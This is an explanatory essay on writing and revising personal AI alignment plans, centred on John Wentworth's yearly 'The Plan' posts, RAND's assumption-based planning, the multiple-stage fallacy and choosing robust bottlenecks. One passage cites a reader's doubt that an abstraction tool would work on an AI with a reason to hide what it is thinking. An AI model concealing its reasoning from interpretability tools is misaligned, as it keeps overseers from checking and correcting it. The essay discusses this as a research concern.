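# Writing and Revising a Personal Alignment Plan as Training in Research Taste

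## Personal alignment plans and research taste

AI alignment is the problem of making an advanced AI system pursue what its designers, or humanity as a whole, intend. A personal alignment plan is one researcher's written account of the steps from today's knowledge to an aligned advanced AI, including where the researcher's own work fits. Some alignment researchers publish such plans and revise them every year. The best-known series is "The Plan", which John Wentworth has posted since 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the field's informal writing appears. Keeping a plan may also train the skill of deciding what to work on, which researchers call research taste, because a written plan lets its author and other people check that decision.

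Checking is the hard part of alignment research because the systems that worry researchers most, AIs far more capable than any person, do not exist yet. A chemist usually learns from an experiment that an idea is bad, but someone who spends five years on a theory of how future AIs will represent their goals may finish it, see colleagues admire it, and still not know whether the problem was the right one. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2021) conceded that researchers can invent measurable proxies for alignment and improve their scores on them. He expected this to bring an aligned AI closer about as much as longer glider flights bring the moon closer. Many researchers do run experiments on today's models and get answers in days, but they cannot yet show directly that success there will carry over to much more capable systems.

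### Plans, agendas and forecasts

People in the field use the word "plan" loosely. *What makes a good AI safety plan*, from the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, offers a usable test: a plan has to answer "who does what, when, how and why?" A list of goals fails this test, and so does a list of predictions.

A research agenda fails this test too, because a researcher could answer every question on it without anybody having explained how the answers lead to a safe AI. Wentworth's 2021 post lists questions of this sort, such as whether a bacterium is an agent, what kind of mathematical object human values are, and whether a given neural network contains smaller agents with goals of their own. The list alone would be an agenda, but it becomes part of a plan because Wentworth also argues why confusion about these questions blocks progress and explains what he would do with the answers.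 A plan also pushes its author to work backwards at least some of the time, choosing the next step from what the final goal requires, while an agenda lets its author work forwards from what looks doable now.

A forecast describes what will happen and doesn't include the forecaster's own actions. A personal plan can contain forecasts. The planner needs timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some named level, such as human-level general ability. The planner may also describe a modal path, the course of events that looks most likely, without committing to bring it about. A plan can also take the form of a forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a detailed scenario, but the group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. This is a plan,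 but heads of government would have to carry it out.

Plans published by AI companies raise a similar question about who acts. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Dickens (2026) analysed Google's April 2025 safety plan, which he considered the best he knew of from a leading company. He listed eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work. For instance, capabilities must improve at a fairly predictable pace, and Google must in future choose to spend enough of its computing power on alignment research even when it has more profitable uses for it. These are load-bearing assumptions, beliefs that would make the plan fail or change which problem is worth working on if they proved false. Google's management can at least influence how the company uses its computing power, but a lone researcher who wrote the same assumption into a personal plan would be planning somebody else's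 behaviour.

In the comments under *The Plan* (2022), a reader asked Wentworth whether he still meant to work out the theory and train an aligned AI unilaterally. He answered that one of the most common ways to have no effect is to make plans for a "we" that will never follow them. On his account, a real plan treats an action as controllable only if the planner can take it alone. Other people may appear in the plan, but only doing what they would predictably do anyway. For example, he cannot plan on a large AI company becoming well run, but he can write a paper on his theory in the hope that a few complex-systems theorists will become absorbed in it, because writing the paper is up to him and theorists do get absorbed in papers.

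BlueDot Impact wants nearly the opposite, a set of actions for many people that would leave the world in a good state if everyone carried them out. It considers even a complete solution to alignment insufficient, since misuse of AI and authoritarian governments would remain. Hardly any personal plan meets that standard. People coordinating across a field need this broader version, but a single researcher deciding what to do next gets more from Wentworth's, because it makes clear right away that any step that depends on someone else's cooperation is a prediction about that person.

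### What researchers mean by taste

Research taste here means the ability to judge, before doing the work, which problems and approaches will prove fruitful. An instructor who has watched alignment researchers plan their way through puzzle games describes taste as implicit prediction. On this account, people who do real research in a field for long enough get decent at guessing which directions will work, through a lot of trial and error and what they pick up from mentors. The instructor doubts that these guesses are reliable unless people also train their calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the stated things happen. The instructor became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours but found that little of the skill carried over to questions that mattered personally. The instructor also thinks everyone is still guessing about what good taste looks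 like in research meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. A researcher's record of productive experiments or interesting theory is not direct evidence that the work will be relevant to AIs far more capable than present ones.

Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, is more optimistic about learning taste. Neel Nanda works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained neural network represent and do. He argues that taste looks mystical from outside but is mostly learnable. For him, it covers any open-ended decision in a project, including whether to spend another week on an odd result. He divides it into intuition, conceptual understanding of the field and a sense of the bigger strategic picture, and he adds conviction, the stubbornness that keeps people going through bad months. He compares developing taste to training a neural network, which begins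 with poor guesses and improves with data. Researchers get that data more slowly for some decisions than for others. They may learn the same day that they designed an experiment badly, but it can take months to learn that they chose a bad project. Nanda warns that researchers usually develop conviction long before their intuitions are correct.

Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, gives the narrowest definition of taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021): roughly, the ability to choose good problems. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he also includes choosing good avenues of attack, and he distinguishes both from technique, such as training models and programming well. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop than technique. *A model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with people who had done good research, points to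 a likely cause: feedback seems to be worse in research than in programming or startups.

These accounts treat several abilities as one, though a researcher can be much better at some than at others. An interpretability researcher who predicts that a certain part of a network will respond to French text is predicting a result, and can check it the same day. Choosing between two techniques for finding such parts is choosing a method, and a few months of use will show which was better. Deciding whether finding them is a sensible way to make later, much stronger systems safe is judging the problem itself, and there is no date by which the researcher will know the answer. Nanda believes that improving at one kind of research judgement often helps with the others, so people could practise on the kinds with quick feedback. He also says that taste often transfers poorly from one field to another,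 so how much this practice would help with alignment depends on whether aligning a superhuman AI is more like a later stage of present machine-learning research or more like a new field.

Olah's exercises are an attempt to get round the shortage of feedback. Testing an idea properly takes months, so a researcher gets only a few verdicts a year. He suggests cheaper and noisier ones:

- write a list of research ideas, have a respected mentor score each from 1 to 10, and talk through the disagreements;
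- pay attention when other people try an idea you once had, and compare the outcome with what you expected;
- interview researchers about how they pick problems;
- read the history of science for cases in which some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored;
- ask where your own taste, and that of the people around you, has gone wrong in the last few years.

Olah calls the piece a rough note and says he is hardly an expert. Christian Szegedy, one of the researchers whose replies he collected, objects to relying on mentors and says that most of his own mistakes came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Olah sees truth in that but warns readers about survivorship bias, because the people who ignored their mentors and failed are not around to give advice. Alignment has a further problem, which is that a mentor's score is a useful substitute for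 a result only if the mentor has seen results, and mentors haven't seen results on the largest questions in this field either.

In another reply on the list, Preetum Nakkiran recommends writing a proposal of a few pages before committing to anything for more than a month. The researcher should explain why the question is interesting, why the answer would be valuable and what they expect to find, then get feedback on the proposal. For longer spans, he recommends a research statement or plan. Olah cautions that many of the replies are ways of exercising good taste and don't quite count as exercises for building it. This matters a good deal for yearly plans, which might help people who already judge well to act on their judgement but do little for anyone else.

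Olah observes that researchers get attached to problems they fell into by accident. He suggests taking a week or two every year or two to list other promising directions and ask what one would choose if starting from scratch, which is close to what an honest yearly plan involves. But he also warns against the opposite failure of trying to pick the perfect problem before doing any research, since taste requires close acquaintance with actual research. A newcomer who starts with a grand plan is a fair example of this mistake.

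### "The Plan" and its readers

Wentworth wrote the first post in 2021 as questions and answers. An imaginary interviewer asks for the plan and becomes increasingly incredulous on hearing it, and Wentworth defends one assumption after another in response. Updates followed on 1 December 2022, 29 December 2023 and 31 December 2024, and another around the end of 2025. Steven Byrnes's *My AGI safety research* (2025) similarly combines a review of his year with a plan for the next.

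A reader needs some of Wentworth's vocabulary to follow the revisions. His research centres on natural abstractions, concepts that many different minds would form because of how the world is structured. His example in *The Plan* (2025) is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities, so detailed knowledge of the starting positions soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help. This holds for humans, aliens and superintelligences, so Wentworth expects them all to arrive at the same quantities. A natural latent is a variable that meets the mathematical conditions he and his collaborator David Lorell have worked out for a natural abstraction.

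The hope is that an AI's concepts will overlap with human ones for the same reason. If they do, interpretability researchers could find those concepts inside the network and use them. *The Plan* (2023) describes a "median happy trajectory" that ends in retargeting the search. This is a proposal to find the process inside an AI that searches for ways to reach a goal, and redirect it toward a goal that people choose and write in the AI's own concepts.

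Wentworth's view of which alignment goal to choose has changed. His first plan aimed for ambitious value learning, in which people build an AI that learns human values correctly and optimizes for them. By *The Plan* (2022), he had come to think corrigibility was worth attention as a target for early superhuman systems. A corrigible AI is disposed to accept correction and help its operators fix its mistakes, which may be a more modest goal.

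Three more terms recur. In 2021, Wentworth called alignment preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers had not yet settled which questions to ask or which tools to answer them with. The theory-practice gap is the work needed to make a theory that is right on paper succeed on real systems. A robust bottleneck is a subproblem that blocks many different plans, including ones Wentworth doesn't favour. He says he picks his research by looking for these bottlenecks.

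Readers liked the posts, partly just because they existed. In LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, one reviewer gave the 2021 post a score of +9 and wrote that their younger self would have been thrilled by it. The post left this reviewer feeling able to pursue the same plan and make some progress, which they called a "shockingly high bar" for a purported solution to alignment. The reviewer of the 2022 update gave it +4 in a shorter, less enthusiastic review, writing that somebody working full-time on an approach they feel optimistic about, and writing annual reflections on the work, had been "sorely lacking".

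The votes are weaker evidence. At one count, the 2022, 2023 and 2024 updates had 240, 153 and 123 points. The decline may reflect fading interest, or only that later posts had had less time to collect votes. By 2025, at least one reader had thanked Wentworth for the yearly update but complained that he was not making much progress relative to how close he had said he was. The reader admitted not having followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024, but could make the complaint only because Wentworth had published his expectations. None of the praise shows whether writing the posts improved his judgement.

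The reviewer's "sorely lacking" fits what a newcomer from the private sector found at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. The newcomer asked around thirty people who worked on AI what the overall plan for making it safe was, and found no consensus. Many of them, though very able, did not think about how their own work fitted into a broader plan at all. The newcomer then looked through strategy organisations and forum posts for a comprehensive plan that the field had rallied around, and found none. The number of people asked should not carry much weight, because the conversations were informal and the newcomer admits to having done only light research and to a background that favours strategy. The lack of consensus also doesn't show that people lacked plans. Thirty people could each have an excellent plan and share none of them, and some in the field would call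 that healthy, since a single agreed plan might be wrong. It is more troubling that many had not placed their own work in any plan. The newcomer's test for them was whether AI would be safe if they completely finished what they were working on. The answer was often no, which is reasonable for one project among many, but it leaves open who is supposed to do the rest and whether anyone has checked that the parts fit.

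A personal plan lets a researcher answer that question without waiting for the field to agree. It is less obvious whether writing and revising a plan leads researchers to choose better problems, or brings out assumptions they would otherwise have missed. And when they revise it a year later, what do the revisions show about how their views changed, and whether their work changed too?

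## What a plan contains and which assumptions it brings to light

The 2021 version of *The Plan* contains nearly everything a personal plan can: a goal, steps, an order of work, odds, dates, a rule for changing course, and an alternative Wentworth rejected. He also defends most of it in answers to an imaginary interviewer. A reader who goes through it part by part can work out the beliefs it rests on, including several he never wrote down.

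### The parts of the 2021 plan

Wentworth's plan has four steps, all of which have to happen before advanced AI kills everyone. Step 1 is to sort out "our fundamental confusions about agency", where agency is whatever makes a system count as pursuing goals. Step 2 is ambitious value learning, step 3 is three dots, and step 4 is "profit!" The last two steps are an old joke about business plans with a piece missing, but this plan has a real gap too. It's unclear from the plan whether Wentworth thought people would have nothing left to do once an AI had learned human values and was optimizing for them, or whether he hadn't worked out what came next.

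He spent very little effort defending his goal, ambitious value learning. He wrote that it is the best-case outcome and that it has "ambitious" in the name. Within a year he was taking a different goal seriously.

Most of the detail concerns step 1. Wentworth used "fundamental confusion" to mean that researchers don't know which questions about agency matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore, or how to divide the problem into parts. He contrasted this with putting a satellite into orbit, where engineers know the subproblems and are fairly confident that the same division will work for the next launch.

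Wentworth put abstraction first because he thought that confusion about it was holding up many other problems. He wanted to build a "thermometer of abstraction", a tool that would take a trained neural network or a simulated environment and output its concepts in a standard form. Researchers could then measure whether a network has a concept of a tree, or of human values, instead of arguing about it. Selection theorems come next, which are mathematical results about the properties that a process such as evolution or machine-learning training tends to produce in the systems it selects. For example, both evolved and trained systems tend to consist of fairly separate modules, and Wentworth wanted a proof of when and why. Engineers could rely on such a proof for new kinds of system, whereas a curve fitted to existing networks might fail on an unusual one.

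Wentworth gave the plan a better than 50/50 chance of working in time. His median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level general ability, was 10 to 15 years. He called this a gut estimate based on how much the previous decade of progress had surprised him. He expected the field to go from not knowing what questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools within about five years. He got this figure by "eyeballing" the rate of progress and adding a gut feeling about how close the ideas were. He also made a forecast that he could check soon. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, after which some engineers would apply them to interpretability while he worked on other things.

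The interviewer is most shocked by how little AGI timelines affected Wentworth's choice of work. Wentworth wrote that he wouldn't change strategy much unless timelines shrank to about 18 to 24 months. He thought nearly all the available gains would come from becoming less confused, so a researcher should work on that for as long as possible, then put together the best thing that current understanding allows when time starts to run out. He expected this last step to take under 12 months, and added a margin for some iteration, for safety and for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's projects will take. If he learned that AGI was two years away, he said, he would spend a few more months making his algorithms efficient, then apply them mainly to interpretability.

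He also described a plan he had decided against, which he called a Simulated Long Reflection. Its supporters would train machine-learning systems to imitate people working on alignment, then let the imitations work for much longer than the people could. If the imitations are accurate, they should do at least as well as the people would have. Of the strategies that might be easier than his own, this was the main one for which he knew of no probably fatal flaw.

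He gave three reasons for leaving it to others. First, an understanding of agency in general would stay useful whatever kind of AI came along. Second, the imitations would do better if the people they copied had already made a lot of progress on alignment, which is an argument for doing his kind of work first. Third, his gut feeling was that machine learning would not imitate people accurately enough until it was too late. He flagged this last belief as probably the "cruxiest", the one the disagreement most depends on, so anyone who wanted to persuade him to switch to the other plan knew to look for evidence that accurate imitation would arrive early.

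Wentworth was much ruder about a variant called HCH, in which a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can hand parts on to further copies, without limit. He called this an infinite bureaucracy and expected it to fail for the same reasons as real bureaucracies. A reader objected that a careful, hand-picked team could have the copies criticise and check one another's work, which would be wasteful but might well be reliable. Wentworth replied that someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who can, either, so more copies won't help. They didn't settle the argument, but they narrowed it to whether a team can delegate the job of working out which questions to ask. They couldn't have got that far if Wentworth had left HCH out.

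### Who "we" are

Wentworth's 2022 test for a real plan also helps in reading the 2021 version. The test lets planners control only what they can do alone. In his experience, people who plan for a "we" tend to take political-looking actions that promote the plan symbolically without getting anyone to carry it out. He added that the "we" is usually too dysfunctional to carry out the plan even if every member wants to, which he believes is true of practically every organization with more than ten people.

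The word "we" makes a prediction look like a decision. "We will test every model thoroughly before release" sounds like something a person could decide to do. If the planner specifies who "we" are, the sentence might become "The managers of four competing companies will each hold back a profitable product until the tests are finished." This is a forecast about what those managers will do, and the planner now has to give reasons for believing it.

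Wentworth's own post contains a good example. He wrote that "we'll" go from a field without shared questions to one with a roadmap and a toolset in about five years. In the next sentence he backed off, saying that at the very least he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, and that whether anyone else would join him was "a more open question". The first forecast requires dozens of researchers with theories of their own to adopt a common approach, while the second requires Wentworth and perhaps a few collaborators to finish some difficult research. If only the second came true, he would have his theory but might not have the engineers who were supposed to apply it.

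Step 2, "build an AI", also doesn't say who will do it. In 2022, Wentworth tried to answer this without relying on AI companies being well run. He expected large organizations to drift toward whatever ideas were popular. If alignment researchers came to agree on decoding the concepts inside neural networks and stating goals in terms of those concepts, he thought there was a strong chance that the companies would follow. On his own, he could influence this drift slightly by publicizing that several lines of research were converging, or by training competent people.

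This plan passes his test and is better for it, but it still makes an assumption about other people, which has changed from "the companies will choose well" to "the companies will follow the researchers, and soon enough". A critic can dispute this, for instance by arguing that companies might follow a research fashion in the papers they publish but ignore it in the products they sell. The test also allows plans that rely on cooperation. Someone who wants an international treaty can plan to draft one and predict, with reasons, which governments would sign.

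### Getting the assumptions into one place

In 2022, Rob Bensinger published a challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to produce alignment plans. He was writing up a point that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast, and Nate Soares helped with the editing. All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long worked on the theory of AI agents. OpenAI had just described its own approach to alignment, a version of using relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plans, not even secret ones.

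The three valued plans because "plans force the project to concretely state their crucial assumptions in one place", even though they did not expect events to follow anyone's plan. The people running the project can then notice when two assumptions conflict and, when new information overturns one, trace which other beliefs and policies depended on it. Suppose a company's safety team expects slow, steady progress while its product team is preparing for a sudden jump. If each team keeps its expectations in its own documents, nobody may notice the conflict until the jump happens. Bensinger said a plan could branch where there were big uncertainties, and companies could blur sensitive details, but the plan had to be more concrete than a promise to be especially conscientious about safety once AGI arrived.

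One commenter would have been very surprised if either company had done very little thinking about overall strategy, but less surprised if neither had a consensus view or a clear document. So people may be able to do the thinking without the document. Bensinger argues that the document adds something, but the post contains no evidence either way.

Around 1990, the research organization RAND developed a method of examining plans for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) count an assumption as important only if the organization would have to change its plans significantly if it proved false. Many prominent beliefs fail that test. The Army concept they studied assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces, but its operations would stay the same if it fought alone. The concept's assumption that American long-range weapons would be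 effective passes the test, because the concept would be in serious trouble if they weren't.

The RAND analysts read the Army's documents, interviewed the people who had developed the concept, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 that the developers had stated and eight that were implicit. Looking back at a sample of nine, the analysts judged that only the implicit ones were even arguably important. One military concept is weak evidence for a general pattern, but the same might happen elsewhere, because planners usually state the assumptions they have thought about and have often already adjusted the plan to allow for them.

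In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar worries most about load-bearing assumptions that future events could easily overturn. He reports that a typical use of the method uncovers at least one or two such assumptions that the planners hadn't noticed. Dewar helped invent the method, so he isn't a neutral judge, and he admits that nobody can directly count the surprises it has prevented. Dewar and colleagues had pointed out in 1993 that even the outcome of a single plan proves little without a competing plan to compare it with.

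Applied to the 2021 version of *The Plan*, the same exercise gives something like this:

| Load-bearing assumption | Stated or inferred | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A workable paradigm for studying agents will exist in about five years | Stated, and Wentworth himself calls it "load-bearing" | The theory is not ready when researchers need to build on it |
| Better scores on today's proxies for alignment bring an aligned AI little closer | Stated | Experiments on current models may be a better use of his time |
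| One theory can cover bacteria, markets and neural networks, and will fit whatever AI comes next | Stated | Studying the particular systems that companies are building may pay better |
| Human values are the kind of thing an AI can learn correctly | Inferred | Step 2 has no target |
| Researchers will be able to tell when 18 to 24 months remain | Inferred | Wentworth keeps working on theory until it is too late to switch |
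| Whoever builds the first dangerous AI will know of the theory and use it | Inferred | A correct solution exists and makes no difference |

Some of the inferred assumptions are easy to find. Wentworth listed "What even are 'human values'?" among the questions nobody knew how to answer, but he did not add that step 2 works only if the answer takes a particular form. A commenter spotted the last assumption, pointing out that the inventor of AGI might have no connection to the alignment community, or might know of its solution and not be convinced by it.

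The table leaves out the estimate of 10 to 15 years, although a sceptical reader would probably attack it first. If someone had convinced Wentworth that the real figure was five years, he would have continued the same work under his own rule, but with a much lower chance of finishing. So somebody deciding whether to bet on the plan should care a lot about the estimate, while Wentworth could mostly ignore it when choosing what to do next.

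Stating an assumption lets other people challenge it, and they challenged the five-year figure. The imaginary interviewer had asked why the theory of agency should now advance so much faster than it had at MIRI. Wentworth answered that MIRI had been asking slightly the wrong questions, because it wanted to design an AI with certain guarantees instead of studying agents in general, including existing ones. For example, MIRI had treated agents that copy themselves as a problem about proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth saw the same problem as a starting point for a model of evolution, which researchers could check against biology.

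A MIRI researcher replied that the group had been pursuing the general theory all along. He thought Wentworth should find MIRI's lack of progress at least as discouraging as if MIRI had spent half as long doing exactly what Wentworth was doing. He conceded that this was not a huge adjustment, since on average only about four people had worked publicly on the problem over the previous decade. Wentworth agreed with much of this but maintained that the general theory had not been MIRI's main objective for most of its history. After the exchange, readers could see what the five-year figure depended on and roughly how far the critic would discount it.

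In the same exchange, Wentworth realized his post hadn't emphasized that a large chunk of his 50/50 came from other people's work playing a central role, with the MIRI team at the top of the list. The figure was therefore not the odds that his own research would solve the problem.

### What "better than 50/50" requires

Once somebody has listed the assumptions, they can put a probability on each and multiply. If a plan has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and success at one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For the whole plan to have a 50% chance, each step needs a chance of 0.5^(1/5), or about 87%. Wentworth gave no odds for single steps, but a reader can still ask whether anyone should be 87% sure that the builders of the first dangerous AI will use his theory.

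Yudkowsky makes a well-known objection to this kind of calculation in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiply to a little under 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed the first four stages. On Silver's numbers, he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*).

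Yudkowsky identified three mistakes in multiplying the probabilities of stages. The most important is to use the wrong probabilities. The probability for stage five should be the chance that Trump passes it given that he has passed the first four, and if he has, he is a stronger candidate than he looked in August. Yudkowsky thinks people adjust too little for this even when they know they should, because imagining a surprise changes their estimates less than seeing one. The second mistake is to forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. The third is to avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%. If nobody goes above 80%, a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

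The first mistake makes a big difference to the five-step plan. Suppose every step depends on the same question, such as whether natural abstractions exist in the way Wentworth thinks, and there's an 80% chance that they do. If they do, each step succeeds 95% of the time. If they don't, each succeeds only 20% of the time. Each step still has an 80% chance of success overall, because 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80. But the chance that all five succeed is now 0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.2⁵, or about 62%, nearly double the earlier answer. About half of the remaining risk comes from the underlying question, which gives the planner a strong reason to investigate it first.

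Adding a second path to one step of a plan can raise the overall odds only slightly. Wentworth described two routes to a workable paradigm, one through measuring abstractions and the other through proving and testing a few selection theorems. If each has an independent 80% chance, at least one succeeds 96% of the time. But the other four steps still have to go well, so the plan's total odds rise only from 33% to 39%. To raise them much further, the planner needs alternatives for the later steps too. Wentworth said his odds included many variations on these two routes as well as "entirely different paths", and other people's research would supply some of those. He didn't describe them, so readers can't check that part of his 50/50 estimate.

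Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that people should never reason by multiplying stages. His most extreme example came from Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied around 30 probabilities to estimate the odds that cryonics works, that is, that people frozen after death will one day live again. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), calling the fallacy "a way to screw up predictive modeling", which doesn't rule out multiplying stages properly. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post complained that he had not shown where Kaufman went wrong, but one partly defended him. On Kaufman's numbers, there was only about a 3% chance that somebody would get frozen and stay frozen without mishap. The commenter argued that if this happened anyway, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become big and successful, in which case most of the later obstacles would be smaller too. Adjusting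 some 30 estimates for each other in this way would be very hard.

Another commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, regularly multiplied the probabilities of stages and made good predictions. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, is more cautious than Yudkowsky and calls the fallacy "purported". It says Silver might not have been wrong to give Trump a low chance in August, because Trump's win surprised many people. It considers it more likely that Silver erred in thinking that if Trump passed the first four stages, he would still have at best even odds at each of the last two.

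The calculation is still worth doing for a personal plan, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have worked. Planners who get a low number may be right to reply that the steps are correlated, but that's another assumption, so they should write down what they think connects the steps. In Wentworth's case, a proof about abstraction would make a good interpretability tool more likely, but it's hard to see why it would make a company more likely to use the tool against its commercial interests.

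### Assumptions that nobody questions

Writing an assumption down only helps if the writer or a reader can imagine it being false. Often people don't write an assumption down because it doesn't look like one. In late 2000, Dewar and his colleagues told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback, then agreed it would be sensible to consider possible downturns. The market fell before the company had finished that work. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), an organization's unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption its leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

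Imagining the failure isn't always enough either. Dewar opens his book with a group of American military officers in 1940 trying to identify events that could lead to war. One of them suggests a Japanese air attack on a US Navy base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss the idea without considering it.

Wentworth's question-and-answer format is a sensible way to look for weak points, but he made up the interviewer, who could only ask what Wentworth thought of asking. The interviewer presses him on timelines, engineering and MIRI's slow progress. A real reader asked whether his insights about abstraction might also help people build unaligned AI. Wentworth answered that he was concerned enough to have considered keeping the work secret. He thought publishing was strongly positive on balance while the insides of AI systems remained so hard to understand, and said that another slump in AI progress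 could change his mind. He had weighed an important assumption and knew what could change his view, but none of this was in the plan. Another reader doubted that the abstraction thermometer could ever run fast enough to be useful, especially on an AI with a reason to hide what it was thinking.

Dewar recommends giving an outsider the list of assumptions with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." People find it hard to resist adding to such a list, and he says planners have found some of their most critical hidden assumptions this way. But the outsider needs a different perspective. LessWrong readers are good at finding holes in an argument about abstraction, but many already share Wentworth's belief that the central problem is technical, so they may be less likely to question that than, say, a civil servant.

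Planning can also create assumptions. Dewar imagines a company that responds to a cheaper rival by modernizing its factory. The company now depends on equipment arriving on time and interest rates staying stable, which it didn't before. Similarly, Wentworth's rule about the last 18 to 24 months makes him depend on advance warning that AGI is coming, because he decided to put off the practical work until near the end. A researcher who always keeps something ready to use wouldn't need that warning.

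Revising a plan every year could expose more of its assumptions or make them harder to challenge. Dewar and colleagues expected repeated reviews to turn up more of an organization's assumptions over time. But Dewar also warns that old assumptions can become so habitual in an organization that nobody feels able to challenge them, and a researcher who has built five years of work on a belief may find it similarly hard to question.

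Blank steps are even harder to check. Dewar and colleagues found their method less useful on tentative plans, because planners who haven't yet made hard choices haven't revealed what they are relying on. Readers could ask what Wentworth had to believe for abstraction to be the right choice over several other things he could have worked on, but they could do much less with step 3, which was blank.

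Bensinger passed on a second challenge from Yudkowsky to readers. Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of writing up their views on OpenAI's plan, and they wanted people to write down their own views before the two of them could influence anybody. They hoped the replies would make their post unnecessary. A reader of somebody's personal plan can do the same by listing what could go wrong before looking at the author's list.

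## Choosing a problem that many plans depend on

Wentworth has published and defended his plan for years, but he says he isn't trying to make it happen. He explains why in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), where an optimization target is something a person is working to bring about. He thinks that in a poorly understood field, a plan should instead be a prediction of how things might go, given the planner's own efforts. Its main use is to help the planner find a problem worth solving.

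### The would-be doctor and the amplifier

The obvious plan for an American high-school student who wants to be a doctor is to get into college, study some biology and chemistry, get into medical school and complete residency. Many people have taken this route, so the student can safely treat each step as a goal and put all their effort into reaching it.

Wentworth contrasts this student with someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, a device that uses solid material to strengthen an electrical signal. Nobody had built one or knew what steps it would take. The existing theories didn't work, and people's first concrete plans failed because some assumption was wrong, though it wasn't obvious which. Wentworth thinks surprises were one of the safest things to predict in 1940. A builder who committed to a single plan could easily have spent years on a step that turned out not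 to matter.

His advice to the builder is to look for robust bottlenecks, which comes down to four steps:

1. Write several plans that could each lead to the goal.
2. Treat each plan, including the modal path, as a prediction and ask how likely events are to go that way.
3. List the subproblems that would block each plan.
4. Work on a subproblem that blocks most of them.

If Wentworth had been trying to invent an amplifier in 1940, he would have made sure he could build prototypes quickly, even from strange materials, and looked for ways to see the fields and charges inside them. When he got an odd result, he would have worked out which variables he had to control to reproduce it. He would also have looked for models that explained many results at once. This work would have sped up almost any approach to building an amplifier. The insights that mattered in the end concerned very pure silicon,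 dopants (traces of other elements that change how a material conducts) and the surfaces between different materials. Wentworth suggests that his approach might have drawn attention to some of these.

He chose this example knowing how the story ended, so it works better as an illustration of the method than as evidence for it. The amplifier builder also had an advantage that alignment researchers lack. Even after picking the wrong bottleneck, the builder could test whether a prototype amplified a signal.

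Wentworth thinks even the student might benefit from using the method. Some students fail the medical-school entrance exam, find the training too hard or discover that they don't like medicine. A student who takes a more widely useful degree than pre-med loses little if medicine works out and has other options if it doesn't. In the comments, a reader compared this to the essayist Paul Graham's advice to "stay upwind", as a glider pilot does. Graham recommends mathematics over economics to an undecided student because moving from mathematics to economics is easier than the reverse. But Graham's advice is for a student who wants to keep several goals open, while Wentworth has one goal and doesn't know how to reach it.

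### Putting numbers on it

Another reader, under *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, said the post had strongly influenced what they worked on but found it a bit vague and wanted a more general formulation. Wentworth gives no formula. The one below is not his, but it is a simple way to write the method down:

score(j) = Σᵢ p(i) × b(i, j)

The weight of plan i, p(i), is the chance that events will roughly follow that plan if they turn out well. The weights add up to 1. The term b(i, j) is the chance that plan i can't succeed until somebody solves subproblem j. The planner multiplies the two numbers for each plan and adds up the results to get the score, which is the chance that a good outcome depends on solving j.

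Suppose a planner has four plans and three candidate problems, A, B and C, and is certain which problems block which plans:

| Plan | Weight at first | Weight after bad news about plan 1 | Problems that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | A and C |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | B and C |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | B and C |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.15 | None of the three |

At first, A scores 0.4, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. Then new information cuts the weight of plan 1 to 0.1, and the weights of the other plans grow in proportion. A drops to 0.1, but C only to 0.85. Somebody who spent the year on A because plan 1 had the most weight now has to start again, while somebody working on C can carry on. When Wentworth's preferred goal for alignment changed in 2022, he gave this as his reason for continuing to work on abstraction.

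Some surprises would still lower C's score. If plan 4's weight rose to 0.5 and the others shrank in proportion, C would fall to 0.5. The method makes no difference when one plan has nearly all the weight. If a student gives the standard route into medicine a weight of 0.95, the entrance exam scores about 0.95, so the best thing to work on is the next step of that plan.

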